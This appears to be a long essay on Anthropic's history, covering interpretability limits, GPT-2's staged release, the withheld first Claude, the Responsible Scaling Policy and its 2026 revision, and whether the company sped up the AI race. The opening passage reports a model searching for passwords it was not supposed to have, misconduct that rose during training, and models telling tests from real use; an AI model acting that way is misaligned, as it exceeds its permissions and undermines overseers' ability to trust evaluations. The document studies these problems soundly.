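Critics object that these methods account for only a small part of what a model does, and Anthropic's own results support this objection. In a follow-up to the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, the researchers used the test-related features to predict which of 1,000 answers from an earlier copy of the model would involve misconduct, and the predictions were only slightly better than chance.

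Labels can also mislead. During the work on Mythos Preview, the researchers strengthened a feature for "unsafe and risky code" in a situation where the model had been searching for passwords it wasn't supposed to have. The model became more likely to stop and refuse, although the label might suggest it would search more. Weakening the feature also reduced the searching, because the model did the task by ordinary means. Their explanation is that the feature represents both the risky action and its wrongness. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

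When the researchers tried to find out why some kinds of misconduct had become more common during later training, they couldn't trace the change to particular features. In some cases, a simple text search of the training data was more informative.

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind made sparse autoencoders a lower priority in 2025, after a simpler method proved better at detecting harmful requests. Nanda had helped write the 2021 transformer paper, so he was not hostile to the field.

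Anthropic's researchers accept most of these limits. They wrote that their failure to find features for deception in Sonnet 4.5 was "far from airtight" as evidence that there was no deception. They argue that a partial view can still reveal a gap between a model's behaviour in tests and in use, which behavioural tests alone could miss. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment supports this argument because its controls showed an effect that the model's written answers had not revealed.

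Interpretability is thus more reliable for flagging possible problems than for showing that a model has none. When a suspicious feature becomes active, staff can read the transcript and find out why, but when none does, the autoencoder may just lack the right feature, as it lacked features for many of London's boroughs.

The need for something better has since grown. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that the internal representations of Claude Sonnet 5 could largely distinguish tests from real use, though it had so far seen only modest effects on behaviour.

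## Deciding when to release a model: staged release, the withheld Claude and the Responsible Scaling Policy

Testing a model before release protects people only if the company is willing to hold the model back when the results are bad. Anthropic's founders had been debating when to release models since GPT-2, before they had good ways to test them. At Anthropic, they first withheld a working chatbot for about a year, and later published rules requiring stronger safeguards for more capable models.

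### GPT-2 in four stages

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only a small version, withholding the full model, the training text and the training code. The company worried that people would use the model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work, and called its decision an experiment that would give the field time to discuss the consequences.

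| Month in 2019 | Largest version available to the public |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) |

Between releases, OpenAI shared the larger versions with outside research groups. One group, at Cornell University, asked people to rate the credibility of news stories written by the model. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Going from the 774-million version to the full model therefore added little to the danger OpenAI had worried about most. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

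Many researchers thought withholding the model was a publicity stunt. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping the model, spreading fear and making the science harder to reproduce. In August two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, showed that withholding the model could not work for long by releasing their own copy of the full version, which they had trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI held its model back for nearly nine months, but for the last two and a half anyone could download a close substitute. Some AI safety researchers have since made the opposite complaint, that OpenAI withheld the model but published results and methods that encouraged competitors to build larger ones.

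Nobody can tell whether the staged release prevented any harm, because there was so little misuse to prevent. But it gave OpenAI's policy and safety staff practice in making release decisions in steps and gathering evidence between them.

Some of those staff took the practice to Anthropic. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, three of the seven people OpenAI credited with the February announcement, were among Anthropic's founders. Clark also co-wrote the November report on the staged release with Amanda Askell, who moved to Anthropic too, and with Miles Brundage and the first author, Irene Solaiman, who did not.

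### The Claude that Anthropic kept back

Anthropic did not release its April 2022 assistant to the public. In a March 2023 statement of its views on AI safety, the company wrote that it had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of deploying it. According to the Wikipedia article on Anthropic, as copied by PrivacyTools, the company finished the model slightly later, that summer, and wanted to avoid starting a hazardous race.

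Anthropic stands to gain from this explanation, since a company that gave up a head start for safety looks more trustworthy than one that wasn't ready. No internal document from 2022 that would settle the question has become public, but there is other relevant evidence.

Lack of money is an unlikely reason. Anthropic announced $580 million in new funding in April 2022, nearly five times what it had raised the year before. Most of it came from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed that November. But Anthropic would still have needed time to acquire the computers and hire the support staff to serve millions of people, and it was a small laboratory with no experience of running a product.

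The assistant also had obvious faults. It refused too many requests, made up web links and failed to resist about a third of the attacks that paid workers tried on Anthropic's models that year. But ChatGPT had the same kinds of faults when OpenAI released it. Such faults might explain why a careful company would delay a release by some months, but they could hardly have stopped a company that was determined to be first.

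The timing of Claude's eventual release fits a wish to avoid provoking competitors. In the March 2023 statement, Anthropic said it had begun deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed. ChatGPT had closed most of that gap, and avoiding provocation stops being a reason to wait once a competitor has released a similar model. If Anthropic had only been waiting to finish its safety tests, the release date would have depended on those tests. The company's research supports the other half of its explanation, since in 2022 it published studies of red-teaming, human feedback and Constitutional AI that used such models.

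The most likely explanation is that Anthropic held Claude back mainly to avoid speeding up an AI race, that it had useful research to do with the model in the meantime, and that not being ready for customers made the decision easier. Holding Claude back meant that Anthropic then spent about three years catching up with OpenAI commercially.

Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude also differed from GPT-2's staged release. OpenAI had announced the model it was withholding, whereas Anthropic withheld Claude without publicity but published the method. A competitor could therefore learn how to build such an assistant without seeing how well people liked it.

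### How a rumour hurried ChatGPT

Word of Claude got out even though Anthropic held it back. *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), by Deepa Seetharaman and Echo Wang of Reuters, republished in Daily Sabah as *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, reports that in 2022 some OpenAI staff were working on a "super-assistant" while John Schulman was separately working on a chat interface. At one point managers considered launching the assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022 they heard rumours that Anthropic was building a chatbot. Sam Altman told staff to get one ready as fast as they could, and ChatGPT came out two weeks later, on 30 November.

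Daily Sabah attributes the story of Altman's order to four unnamed people familiar with it. They were recalling events from more than three years earlier, while both companies were preparing to sell shares. But the dates are plausible, and the story does not flatter OpenAI, whose own staff are the most likely sources.

If the account is right, Anthropic's unreleased chatbot brought ChatGPT's release forward by about three and a half months, since GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023. This is the best available measurement of how much Anthropic's existence sped up a competitor. The estimate may be too high, because OpenAI could have launched early for other reasons, or too low, because a launch planned for March might have slipped.

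Withholding a model may not prevent a race, because competitors respond to what they think a laboratory has, even if it isn't on sale. The race started even though Anthropic had withheld Claude, and the delay hurt the company commercially.

### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic (2023) published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023, six months after it began selling Claude. The RSP was a public promise about both training and releasing future models. It dealt only with catastrophes, which the company defined as large-scale devastation that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

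The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely copied from the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each level came with requirements for keeping the model from thieves and for letting people use it:

| Level | What the model can do | Protection against theft | Conditions for use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could cause a catastrophe, like a chess program | None | None |
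| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of danger, such as weapons advice too unreliable to be useful | Security against opportunistic attackers | Normal good practice, including training to refuse harmful requests |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without help | Criminals and terrorists are unlikely to succeed, and states can do so only at significant expense | Expert attackers fail to get seriously dangerous help, and software watches for misuse |
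| ASL-4 | To be defined before Anthropic trained an ASL-3 model | To be defined | To be defined |

Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2. The ASL-3 test for misuse was how much a model helped compared with search engines and textbooks, and the test for autonomy was whether it succeeded on half of a list of tasks. A model counted as ASL-3 if it could reach either threshold after further work costing less than 1 percent of what its training had cost. Anthropic did not count safety training in a model's favour, because anyone who stole the model could probably undo it just as cheaply.

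#### The arithmetic of the safety margin

Anthropic cannot test a model continuously during training, so a model could cross a threshold between two tests. To address this, the company drew on its experience with scaling laws. It measured progress in "effective compute", roughly the amount of computation needed to train a model without any improvements in training methods, and estimated this partly from the model's loss. It promised to run the tests every time effective compute grew fourfold, and to design them to trigger a warning at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would cross the threshold.

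Suppose a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. The tests should then start to give warnings at about 100 units. In the worst case, Anthropic tests the model at 99 units, just before a warning would appear, and next tests it at 396. The warning comes late, but the model is still well short of 600 units.

The margin holds only if the tests trigger at a sixth of the dangerous level and dangerous abilities grow steadily enough for effective compute to track them. The second condition was doubtful from the start, because Anthropic's researchers had written in 2022 that particular abilities can appear abruptly. The company also committed to testing every three months, in case cheaper improvements made a finished model more capable.

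When a test gave a warning, the policy set out what to do next:

1. If the safeguards for the next level were ready, staff would switch them on and continue training.
2. If they weren't, staff would pause training and check whether the warning was a false alarm. If it was, the company would write better tests and amend the policy before continuing.
3. If the danger was real, training would stay paused until the safeguards were in place.
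4. If the model had already passed the threshold, staff would lock it away at once, and the chief executive, the head of security and others would decide whether to delete it.

*Responsible Capability Scaling*, which Anthropic wrote in response to the British government, called the promise to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. The company also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause.

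The highest levels depended on research that nobody had done. In its announcement, Anthropic suggested that ASL-4 safeguards might include using interpretability to show that a model was unlikely to do something catastrophic, which interpretability still cannot do.

#### Who could stop a release

The policy made a staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for seeing that the company kept its promises, but it gave nobody a veto. The officer reported every quarter to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group that appoints some of the company's directors but owns no shares in it. The first two officers were Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, the founders who had led the 2020 work on scaling laws. Employees would eventually be able to report violations anonymously. The board could change the policy after consulting the Trust.

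In 2020, Dario Amodei reportedly sought a veto at OpenAI that would have let a safety team under his leadership block any new product at its own discretion. The RSP, by contrast, relied on thresholds written in advance, applied only to catastrophic risks, and could stop a training run as well as a launch. It was also public, so outsiders could criticise Anthropic for breaking it.

The policy was weaker in one respect than a veto at OpenAI would have been. The veto would have divided power between the chief executive and someone who distrusted him. At Anthropic, Amodei was the chief executive, and the officer responsible for the policy was one of his co-founders. The board and the Trust could in principle overrule them, but the policy gave neither body a vote on individual models. An Anthropic employee in the position Amodei had held at OpenAI would have had better information than he did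 and a written promise to cite, but not the power he had asked for.

### Where the policy came from

Anthropic wrote that it had designed its RSP commitments in the spirit of a framework that Paul Christiano and ARC Evals were developing. The founders did not bring the policy with them from OpenAI. ARC Evals, the testing group of Christiano's non-profit, later became the independent organisation METR. On its page about the policy, Anthropic credits the group with "originating and spearheading" the framework.

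ARC Evals (now METR) published its version a week after Anthropic's. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) sets out five parts of a good policy: limits on dangerous capabilities, the protections needed, tests that give early warning, a plan to pause if protections fall behind, and ways for outsiders to check compliance. It credits Christiano with much of the content and design, and Holden Karnofsky, the former OpenAI board member, with help on the framing.

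Several of the people involved had therefore known one another through OpenAI, but the idea came to Anthropic from outside, well after its founding in 2021. Christiano never worked for Anthropic, although he was briefly one of the Trust's first members. His group could discuss the idea with several companies at once, which would have been harder for an employee of one of them.

Supporters hoped the policy would appeal both to people who wanted AI development to stop and to people who thought it too early to worry. *RSPs are pauses done right*, an essay by the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, argued that campaigners for a pause had no coherent proposal, whereas an RSP specified the evidence that would trigger a pause. Critics of the policy objected to its name. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that "responsible scaling" assumes a company can scale responsibly.

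The policy first led Anthropic to add the stricter safeguards to a model in May 2025, 52 months after the founding and 20 months after it published the rules. The safeguards included classifiers to block requests and answers that might help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic was not sure that the model had reached ASL-3, but added them as a precaution. This is good evidence that the policy affected products, but there is no published case of Anthropic pausing a training run because of it.

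### The revision of February 2026

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. On 24 February 2026 the company replaced it with version 3.0, which dropped the promise to pause regardless of what competitors did.

Anthropic (2026) explained the change in a frank account of what had gone wrong:

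- The thresholds were harder to recognise than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models were available by the time such trials finished.
- Governments had acted slowly, and American policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth.
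- One company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic could have kept its promise on paper by defining the higher levels so loosely that it would always comply, but it said this would have defeated the policy's purpose. Competition was also a reason. Semafor reports that an executive told Time it made little sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

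The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company now publishes nonbinding safety goals and grades itself on them. Every three to six months, it also publishes a report on its models' risks, which outside experts must review in some circumstances. It would still delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), which summarizes Time's report. By the end of May, Anthropic had revised the policy three more times.

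#### The reaction

Chris Painter of METR, who had helped frame the original idea and read a draft of the revision, told Time that Anthropic was moving into "triage mode" because ways of measuring and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many well-informed outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any laboratory's safety promises worthless. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to both versions. She thought the company had always cared too much about future catastrophes and too little about present harms such as fraud, and that it was now dropping a "veneer of safety".

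The charge of breaking a commitment is partly fair. Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend the policy, and it changed the promise openly before it would have had to break it. But it had made the promise in advance to bind itself when stopping would be expensive. In 2023 it allowed itself to loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments. It also wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make its own acceptable. By February 2026, ordinary commercial competition was among its reasons for loosening the rules.

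ARC Evals had warned in its 2023 framework that careful companies might slow down while careless ones moved ahead, and had suggested a clause for such cases. A company could continue scaling if it had exhausted every other way of reducing the danger from its competitors, but it would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. This exception would have been more honest than a general release from the promise, because a company could use it only by making a very damaging admission. Anthropic's new risk reports are supposed to describe where its safeguards fall short of what it recommends for the industry, which partly serves the same purpose.

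The company gave up an obligation to stop that outsiders could hold it to. It can still choose to stop, as it showed in November 2026 when it announced a delay to its next large training run.

### Whether the founding sped up the race

Anthropic defends its whole strategy by arguing that it started a "race to the top", in which a careful and commercially successful company puts pressure on its competitors to be careful too. An opposing view, which has gained support within the AI safety community, is that a second laboratory founded by some of OpenAI's best researchers made everyone go faster.

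#### The case that it did

The harshest critics argue that Anthropic's founders were already accelerating AI development with GPT-2 and GPT-3, even when they described their work as safety research. Karen Hao's book on OpenAI gives this argument some support. By her account, Google's leaders refused to pool their resources for one giant model until ChatGPT alarmed them, and Chinese companies and investors were just as hesitant. This is a serious criticism of the founders' careers, but it shows little about the effect of founding Anthropic, because GPT-3 existed before they left and OpenAI's remaining leaders also wanted larger models.

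ChatGPT's launch is better evidence. If Google and the Chinese companies were waiting for something like ChatGPT, whatever hastened its launch also hastened their reactions, though by months rather than years. Anthropic and OpenAI have continued to push each other since. Around late 2024, Amodei moved researchers onto reasoning models after seeing OpenAI succeed with them. In late 2025, a powerful update to Anthropic's coding tool led OpenAI to put more resources into its own.

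Anthropic's plans grew at the same time. In April 2023, a month after Claude's release, TechCrunch published details of a pitch to investors in which the company proposed to spend a billion dollars over 18 months on a model ten times more capable than any then available. Shaya Zarkesh, who joined in October 2024 and led a research infrastructure team, writes in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on capabilities at all. By this account, it then decided to stay near the frontier without advancing it, and finally came to think it desirable to push towards recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that build better AI systems.

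Zarkesh thinks Anthropic sped up the race by advancing the frontier itself, putting pressure on OpenAI and Google, and helping Chinese developers, who trained their models on Claude's outputs. His more original argument is that Anthropic has a reason to keep thinking badly of its competitors, because it justifies racing by saying they cannot be trusted to lead. He believes this has made the company worse at cooperating on a slowdown. The argument is plausible, and it fits a company whose founders left OpenAI largely because they distrusted Altman. But Zarkesh can only report how colleagues reasoned, and he arrived almost four years after the founding. He also gives the company credit for its alignment research, its work on regulation and its recent delay. Jacob Coxon, who spent three years doing research at the two laboratories, was blunter when he resigned from Anthropic in September, saying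 that both cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026).

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, organised a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signers accused the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. The organisers also accused Anthropic of weakening its RSP and lobbying to weaken safety bills (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). The signers include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported more than 1,000 signers by 24 November.

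The number and variety of the signers show how much goodwill the company has lost, but they are poor evidence about whether it is moving too fast. One signer, Guillaume Verdon, founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible and presumably does not object to Anthropic's speed. Another, Igor Babuschkin, helped found a competitor, xAI. They share a fear of one company's power and a dislike of how it describes itself.

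#### The case that it raised standards

Anthropic's best evidence of its influence is the RSP. OpenAI published a broadly similar framework three months after the RSP, and Google DeepMind published one eight months after it. Some companies have also added classifiers to guard against the use of their models for biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union now require the largest developers to publish frameworks of this kind. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, agrees that the companies' voluntary policies served as a foundation for those laws.

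Anthropic deserves only part of the credit. ARC Evals was promoting the idea to several companies, and in the autumn of 2023 the British government was asking developers to publish such policies before its AI safety summit. Without Anthropic, another company might well have adopted such a policy within a few months. Still, ARC Evals and the British government could persuade other companies more easily once a leading laboratory had adopted the idea and was still selling its models.

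Anthropic came first in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index for 2026 and led in five of six categories, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Its overall grade was a C+. The ranking supports the claim that Anthropic is more careful than its competitors, but does not show that Anthropic made them more careful.

A spokesperson quoted in Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026) says that Anthropic has tried to show that careful AI development can succeed commercially, and to get companies to compete on safety. According to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), Amodei argues that safety techniques developed by a leading company eventually spread to the rest. The exchange of drafts and methods between the two laboratories in 2021 and 2022 supports this claim. Zarkesh replies that a company has trouble leading by example once it has alienated the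 people it hoped to influence.

#### What would decide it

Both sides assume that OpenAI watches Anthropic closely and copies it. In the ChatGPT story, OpenAI reacted to a rumoured product within two weeks, whereas its response to the RSP took three months and required much less of it. Competition seems to spread products faster than restraint. On present evidence, the founding probably sped up the race, by a few months in 2022 and by an unknown amount since.

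The internal records of OpenAI and Google would give a better estimate. Launch plans and computing budgets from just before and just after each new Claude would show how much the companies changed because of it. Drafts of their safety frameworks would show whether the companies were responding to Anthropic, ARC Evals or the British government.

The 2026 revision also tests whether Anthropic's example influences other companies. If it does, some of them should have weakened their own policies after Anthropic weakened the RSP. That July, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported a retreat across the industry, though the same commercial pressure could have affected each company separately. Clear evidence that the others were following Anthropic would confirm that it sets standards for the industry, and would also make it responsible for lowering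 them.

The rest of the disagreement is about how much worse the alternative would have been, which no record could settle. People who think that OpenAI alone in the lead would probably have caused a catastrophe, and that Anthropic might not, will accept a faster race to get a more careful competitor. Those who think no company yet knows how to control such systems will see little benefit in a more careful competitor, and will count every lost month of research time as a harm.

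## Whether moving as a group made the difference

At least thirteen people left OpenAI for Anthropic as a group. Each would have known just as much if they had gone to different employers, but they may have been able to do more together.

Training a large language model takes several kinds of expertise, and few people have all of them. One engineer may know which settings are safe to change, and another how the machines tend to fail. Much of this knowledge is tacit, a concept Collins (2001) traces to the physical chemist Michael Polanyi. If only one of the two engineers moves, the new employer may get much less than half of what the pair could do.

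Former colleagues also share habits and have already worked out who does what. In InfoCaptor's *Anthropic Co-founder*, an interview transcript, Tom Brown recalls that OpenAI's safety and scaling groups both reported to the Amodeis and worked together extremely well. They did everything in Slack channels that everyone could read, and kept the habit at Anthropic. In the Anthropic conversation, one founder calls the trust among the founders a "strategic advantage".

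A team that moves together can also bring its mistakes. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish arrived with their 2020 rule for how to divide computation between making a model larger and training it on more text, which DeepMind corrected in 2022.

Founders tend to speak well of their own teamwork, so studies of other industries are a useful check.

### Copying a laser from published papers

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied how laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in 1968 and announced it in 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days. In 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their staff, and later the staff of five North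 American laboratories involved in passing on the technique.

Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished internal reports, although several had tried. Those who succeeded learned by visiting or telephoning a laboratory whose laser worked, or by exchanging staff with it. People who had all the details but had never built the laser could not pass on the skill.

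The experts often didn't know which details mattered. One laser worked because of an electrical property of its transformer that everyone had thought unimportant, and a visitor noticed this only because he had built lasers himself. Another laboratory lost perhaps six months and £2,000 trying to machine its electrodes to an exact mathematical curve. Meanwhile, a second British group had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American group had built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

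This lowers the likely value of the internal documents that Anthropic's founders were reportedly allowed to take, but it is weaker evidence that moving a whole team made a difference. Only four of the twelve transfers of know-how that Collins traced involved someone working at another laboratory for a long period. Visits and calls were enough for the rest.

Anthropic had this kind of contact with OpenAI, whose researchers commented on its drafts in 2021 and 2022. But such help is limited between competitors, who, unlike colleagues, have a reason to hold back. Some of the laser scientists admitted that they answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so a visitor who didn't know what to ask could leave without the crucial detail.

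Collins warned that his example probably suited his argument unusually well, because the field was new and the skill lay in handling physical equipment. Software is a harder case for his argument because a laboratory can copy a program exactly, whereas it has to build its own laser.

### How much of RLHF was unwritten

OpenAI published code for its early human-feedback work on language models. For the 2020 summarising project, it also released the human comparisons and a trained model. Outsiders could therefore test how much the papers left out. In October 2023, Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* described an attempt to match the results of the 2019 code. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilding the 2020 summarising system from scratch.

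They started from open models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained each size four times with different random starting points. They used OpenAI's data, with 116,722 summaries to imitate and 92,858 human comparisons. They used one learning rate throughout, whereas OpenAI had searched for the best rate separately at each stage of training.

The replication worked. Summaries improved with model size, as in the original, and the two larger models outperformed the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released. GPT-3.5, used as the judge, rated the best model's summaries above human ones nearly 80 percent of the time.

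Huang and colleagues list 25 details that a newcomer needs to get right. The 2020 paper misprinted the formula for the random starting values in the preference model's last layer, but the correct version was in the code. They had to work out or guess some of the others:

| Detail | How they arrived at it | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training | Settings from OpenAI's 2019 work | The same text gets a different probability each time, so the KL penalty is unreliable |
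| Use different markers for the end of a summary and for blank space | Their advice against a common shortcut | The model never learns to stop writing |
| Give a summary with no end marker a fixed score of −1 | A guess from OpenAI's code, its released model and the 2019 procedure | The preference model's score for that summary is meaningless |
| Reuse the same posts about 8.6 times in reinforcement learning | A guess, since OpenAI reported a million training examples | Training runs out of posts |

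None of these details is a deep idea, but several can ruin a training run. *Details of implementation of machine learning algorithms* (2022) quotes Ben Bales, who worked at the same company as Huang, as saying that reinforcement learning is hard to reproduce even when researchers share their code, because the code contains many extra details that nobody has fully explained in words.

Most of what the paper left out was therefore in the code, where a patient reader could recover it. That makes it closer to poor documentation than to the laser builders' tacit knowledge. Judgment was harder to copy. In two runs of the smallest model, the reward rose higher than in the other runs, but someone had to read the output to notice that the model had started running its words together without spaces. GPT-3.5 preferred those summaries to human ones less than 20 percent of the time.

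The reproduction was also easier than what Anthropic attempted. Huang and colleagues chose summarising because the texts are short and easy to judge. They had much better hardware and software than anyone had in 2021, and could draw on several years of other people's experience. Most importantly, they reused OpenAI's comparisons, so they never had to recruit, instruct and check the people who made them, which released code does little to help with.

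Researchers who reproduced OpenAI's summarising results say theirs was the first open reproduction of how those results improved with model size. It came three and a half years after OpenAI's paper, whereas Anthropic had a working assistant 19 months after it. Anthropic also had far more money and computers than most outsiders, so the gap doesn't show how much the founders' knowledge helped. The founders can't have brought many of the tricks used in OpenAI's summarising experiments with them, since the people who ran those experiments did not join Anthropic.

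### Moving alone or with colleagues

Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008) compared the two kinds of move directly in banking. In *Can They Take It With Them?*, they followed star security analysts, who research investments such as company shares, and measured their performance after they changed employers. In an earlier version of the paper, Groysberg and Nanda describe the data as a panel of analysts at investment banks from 1988 to 1996.

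On average, a star's performance fell at once after a move and stayed lower for at least five years. The details depended on the kind of move:

- Analysts who moved without other members of their team had one of the steepest declines.
- So did those who moved to a less capable firm.
- Those who moved between equally capable firms did worse for two years.
- Those who moved to a more capable firm, or took other team members along, had no significant decline.

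What looked like individual talent had apparently depended partly on the colleagues and the firm. This is the best evidence of the three studies that moving together has an effect, but nobody assigned the moves at random, and an analyst who can persuade a team to come along may differ from one who can't. Finding no significant decline also doesn't prove that there was none.

Anthropic's founders took colleagues with them, which, according to the findings, should have protected their work. But they moved to a firm with no computers, data or support staff, and moves to weaker firms were among the most damaging. OpenAI had also published much of their method, an advantage that an analyst changing banks would seldom have.

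The group move allows a rough comparison, since it brought a nearly complete team for scaling but only Chris Olah for interpretability. Scaling produced useful results years earlier than interpretability did, mainly because the scaling method already worked in 2020, although the difference also resembles the analysts' pattern.

Jan Leike and Geoffrey Irving also did well after moving alone, Leike to OpenAI and Irving to DeepMind. Both joined large laboratories that already had engineers and computers, and Leike took over an experienced team. This fits the finding that a capable employer can make up for the loss of old colleagues. A start-up lacks that support, so a ready-made team probably matters more to it.

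### What the early staff rebuilt

In an interview, Brown recalls that seven founders started work during the pandemic, unsure whether they would ever make a product, while OpenAI had a billion dollars. A summary accompanying the interview lists the company's early priorities as training infrastructure and securing computing power.

According to *Anthropic Head of Pretraining on Scaling Laws, Compute, and the Future* (2025), a summary of an interview with Nicholas Joseph, who went on to lead pretraining at Anthropic, the early team wrote its own software for spreading training across many machines and tuned how the GPUs worked at the hardware level. It also worked out how cloud companies had laid out their data centres, to get the most from the machines. The machines in a large training run constantly exchange data, so slow connections can leave expensive GPUs waiting.

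Some of this must have drawn on memory. The staff had trained GPT-3 and knew what such a system had to do. Brown had already been through one change of hardware, because OpenAI trained GPT-2 on Google's specialised chips, called TPUs, and GPT-3 on GPUs. But they had to find out the layout of a newly rented data centre for themselves. It is still unknown how much of the training code they rewrote from memory and how much they designed afresh.

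The group didn't keep all of its methods secret. In January 2022, when Anthropic was a year old, Joseph gave a public talk, *Why and how of scaling large language models*, on how to use many machines efficiently in one large training run.

Data collection and red-teaming owed less to memory, since the company worked out its own procedures for both.

Moving as a group made hiring easier. Brown says the first hundred or so employees all came for the company's mission, though they could have had more money and prestige elsewhere. He credits them with keeping office politics out as the company grew to about 2,000 people. This is a founder's flattering view of his own company, but the former OpenAI staff among these early hires already knew the founders and could judge what they were joining, which an ordinary applicant to a company with no product could not.

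The founders had unfinished ideas as well as finished methods. Constitutional AI was one of the company's first big research ideas. In the Anthropic conversation, one founder recalls that he and Dario Amodei had discussed it for some time and the first versions were quite complicated. They simplified it until it mostly required a list of principles and a prompt describing what to look for. An idea at that stage isn't in any paper or code, so it helps if the people discussing it all end up at the same company.

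### Know-how, money and authority

Anthropic's founders also brought a reputation that attracted investors, and they gained control over what the company worked on. A study of the disk-drive industry helps separate the effects of reputation and control from those of know-how, though not completely.

*Knowledge Transfer Through Inheritance* (Agarwal, Echambadi and colleagues, 2004) examined disk-drive makers from 1977 to 1997. Of the 153 firms that entered the industry in those years, 40 were spin-outs, meaning that at least one founder had worked for an existing manufacturer in the previous year. A spin-out had 2.47 such founders on average. The researchers scored each firm's technical know-how by comparing the storage density of its drives with that of the best drives of the same diameter. A firm with the best drive in every diameter it made scored 1.

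The average score was 0.44. After controlling for age, sales and other differences, spin-outs scored 0.14 higher than new firms whose founders came from outside the industry. They were also more likely to survive than any other kind of new entrant, including those backed by an established manufacturer. Higher-scoring parent firms tended to have higher-scoring spin-outs, but the link was modest. A spin-out's expected score was 0.15 higher if its parent scored 1 instead of 0.

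The study shows that founders carry know-how, but it doesn't compare teams with lone founders. It probably also overstates the advantage that Anthropic's founders had over other newcomers, who could read OpenAI's papers. *Jewels in the crown*, a later study of disk-drive founders, is more about teams. It found that the people who led the departures wanted to create something and had run into friction with their employer. The more successful teams chose co-founders with complementary knowledge. Anthropic's founders fit that description, with experience in scaling, engineering, interpretability, policy and management.

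Reputation affects funding because investors often can't judge a new technology. Agarwal and colleagues argue that investors look instead at where the founders used to work. When Anthropic raised its first $124 million, it had no product and had yet to publish its first major papers, so investors were largely relying on the founders' record at OpenAI. The money paid for the computing power the founders needed to apply their know-how. A group with the same skills but without the reputation from GPT-3 would have had far more trouble training a model with 52 billion parameters by the end of the year.

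Authority is harder to separate from know-how, because it helps know-how spread. Agarwal and colleagues argue that founders can establish a practice throughout a company and have good reason to. A hired expert may work in only one department, and may prefer to be the only person who knows how something works.

But the people with authority also decide whether a company uses what its staff already know. In the disk-drive industry, spin-outs introduced all but one of the new drive sizes, although established manufacturers had already developed the technology and chosen not to bring it to market.

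Interpretability at OpenAI followed a similar course. OpenAI kept more of the experienced people but let most of the work lapse, while Anthropic funded the research for years before it affected the company's product testing. If the number of experienced people had been decisive, OpenAI should have stayed ahead.

Olah wasn't sure that a new company was the right way to get that freedom. In the Anthropic conversation, he says he doubted whether more AI laboratories would be good for the world and argued for a long time for a non-profit devoted to safety research, until practical constraints changed his mind. Another founder says they could not have pursued the work as a physics professor because AI needed so much capital.

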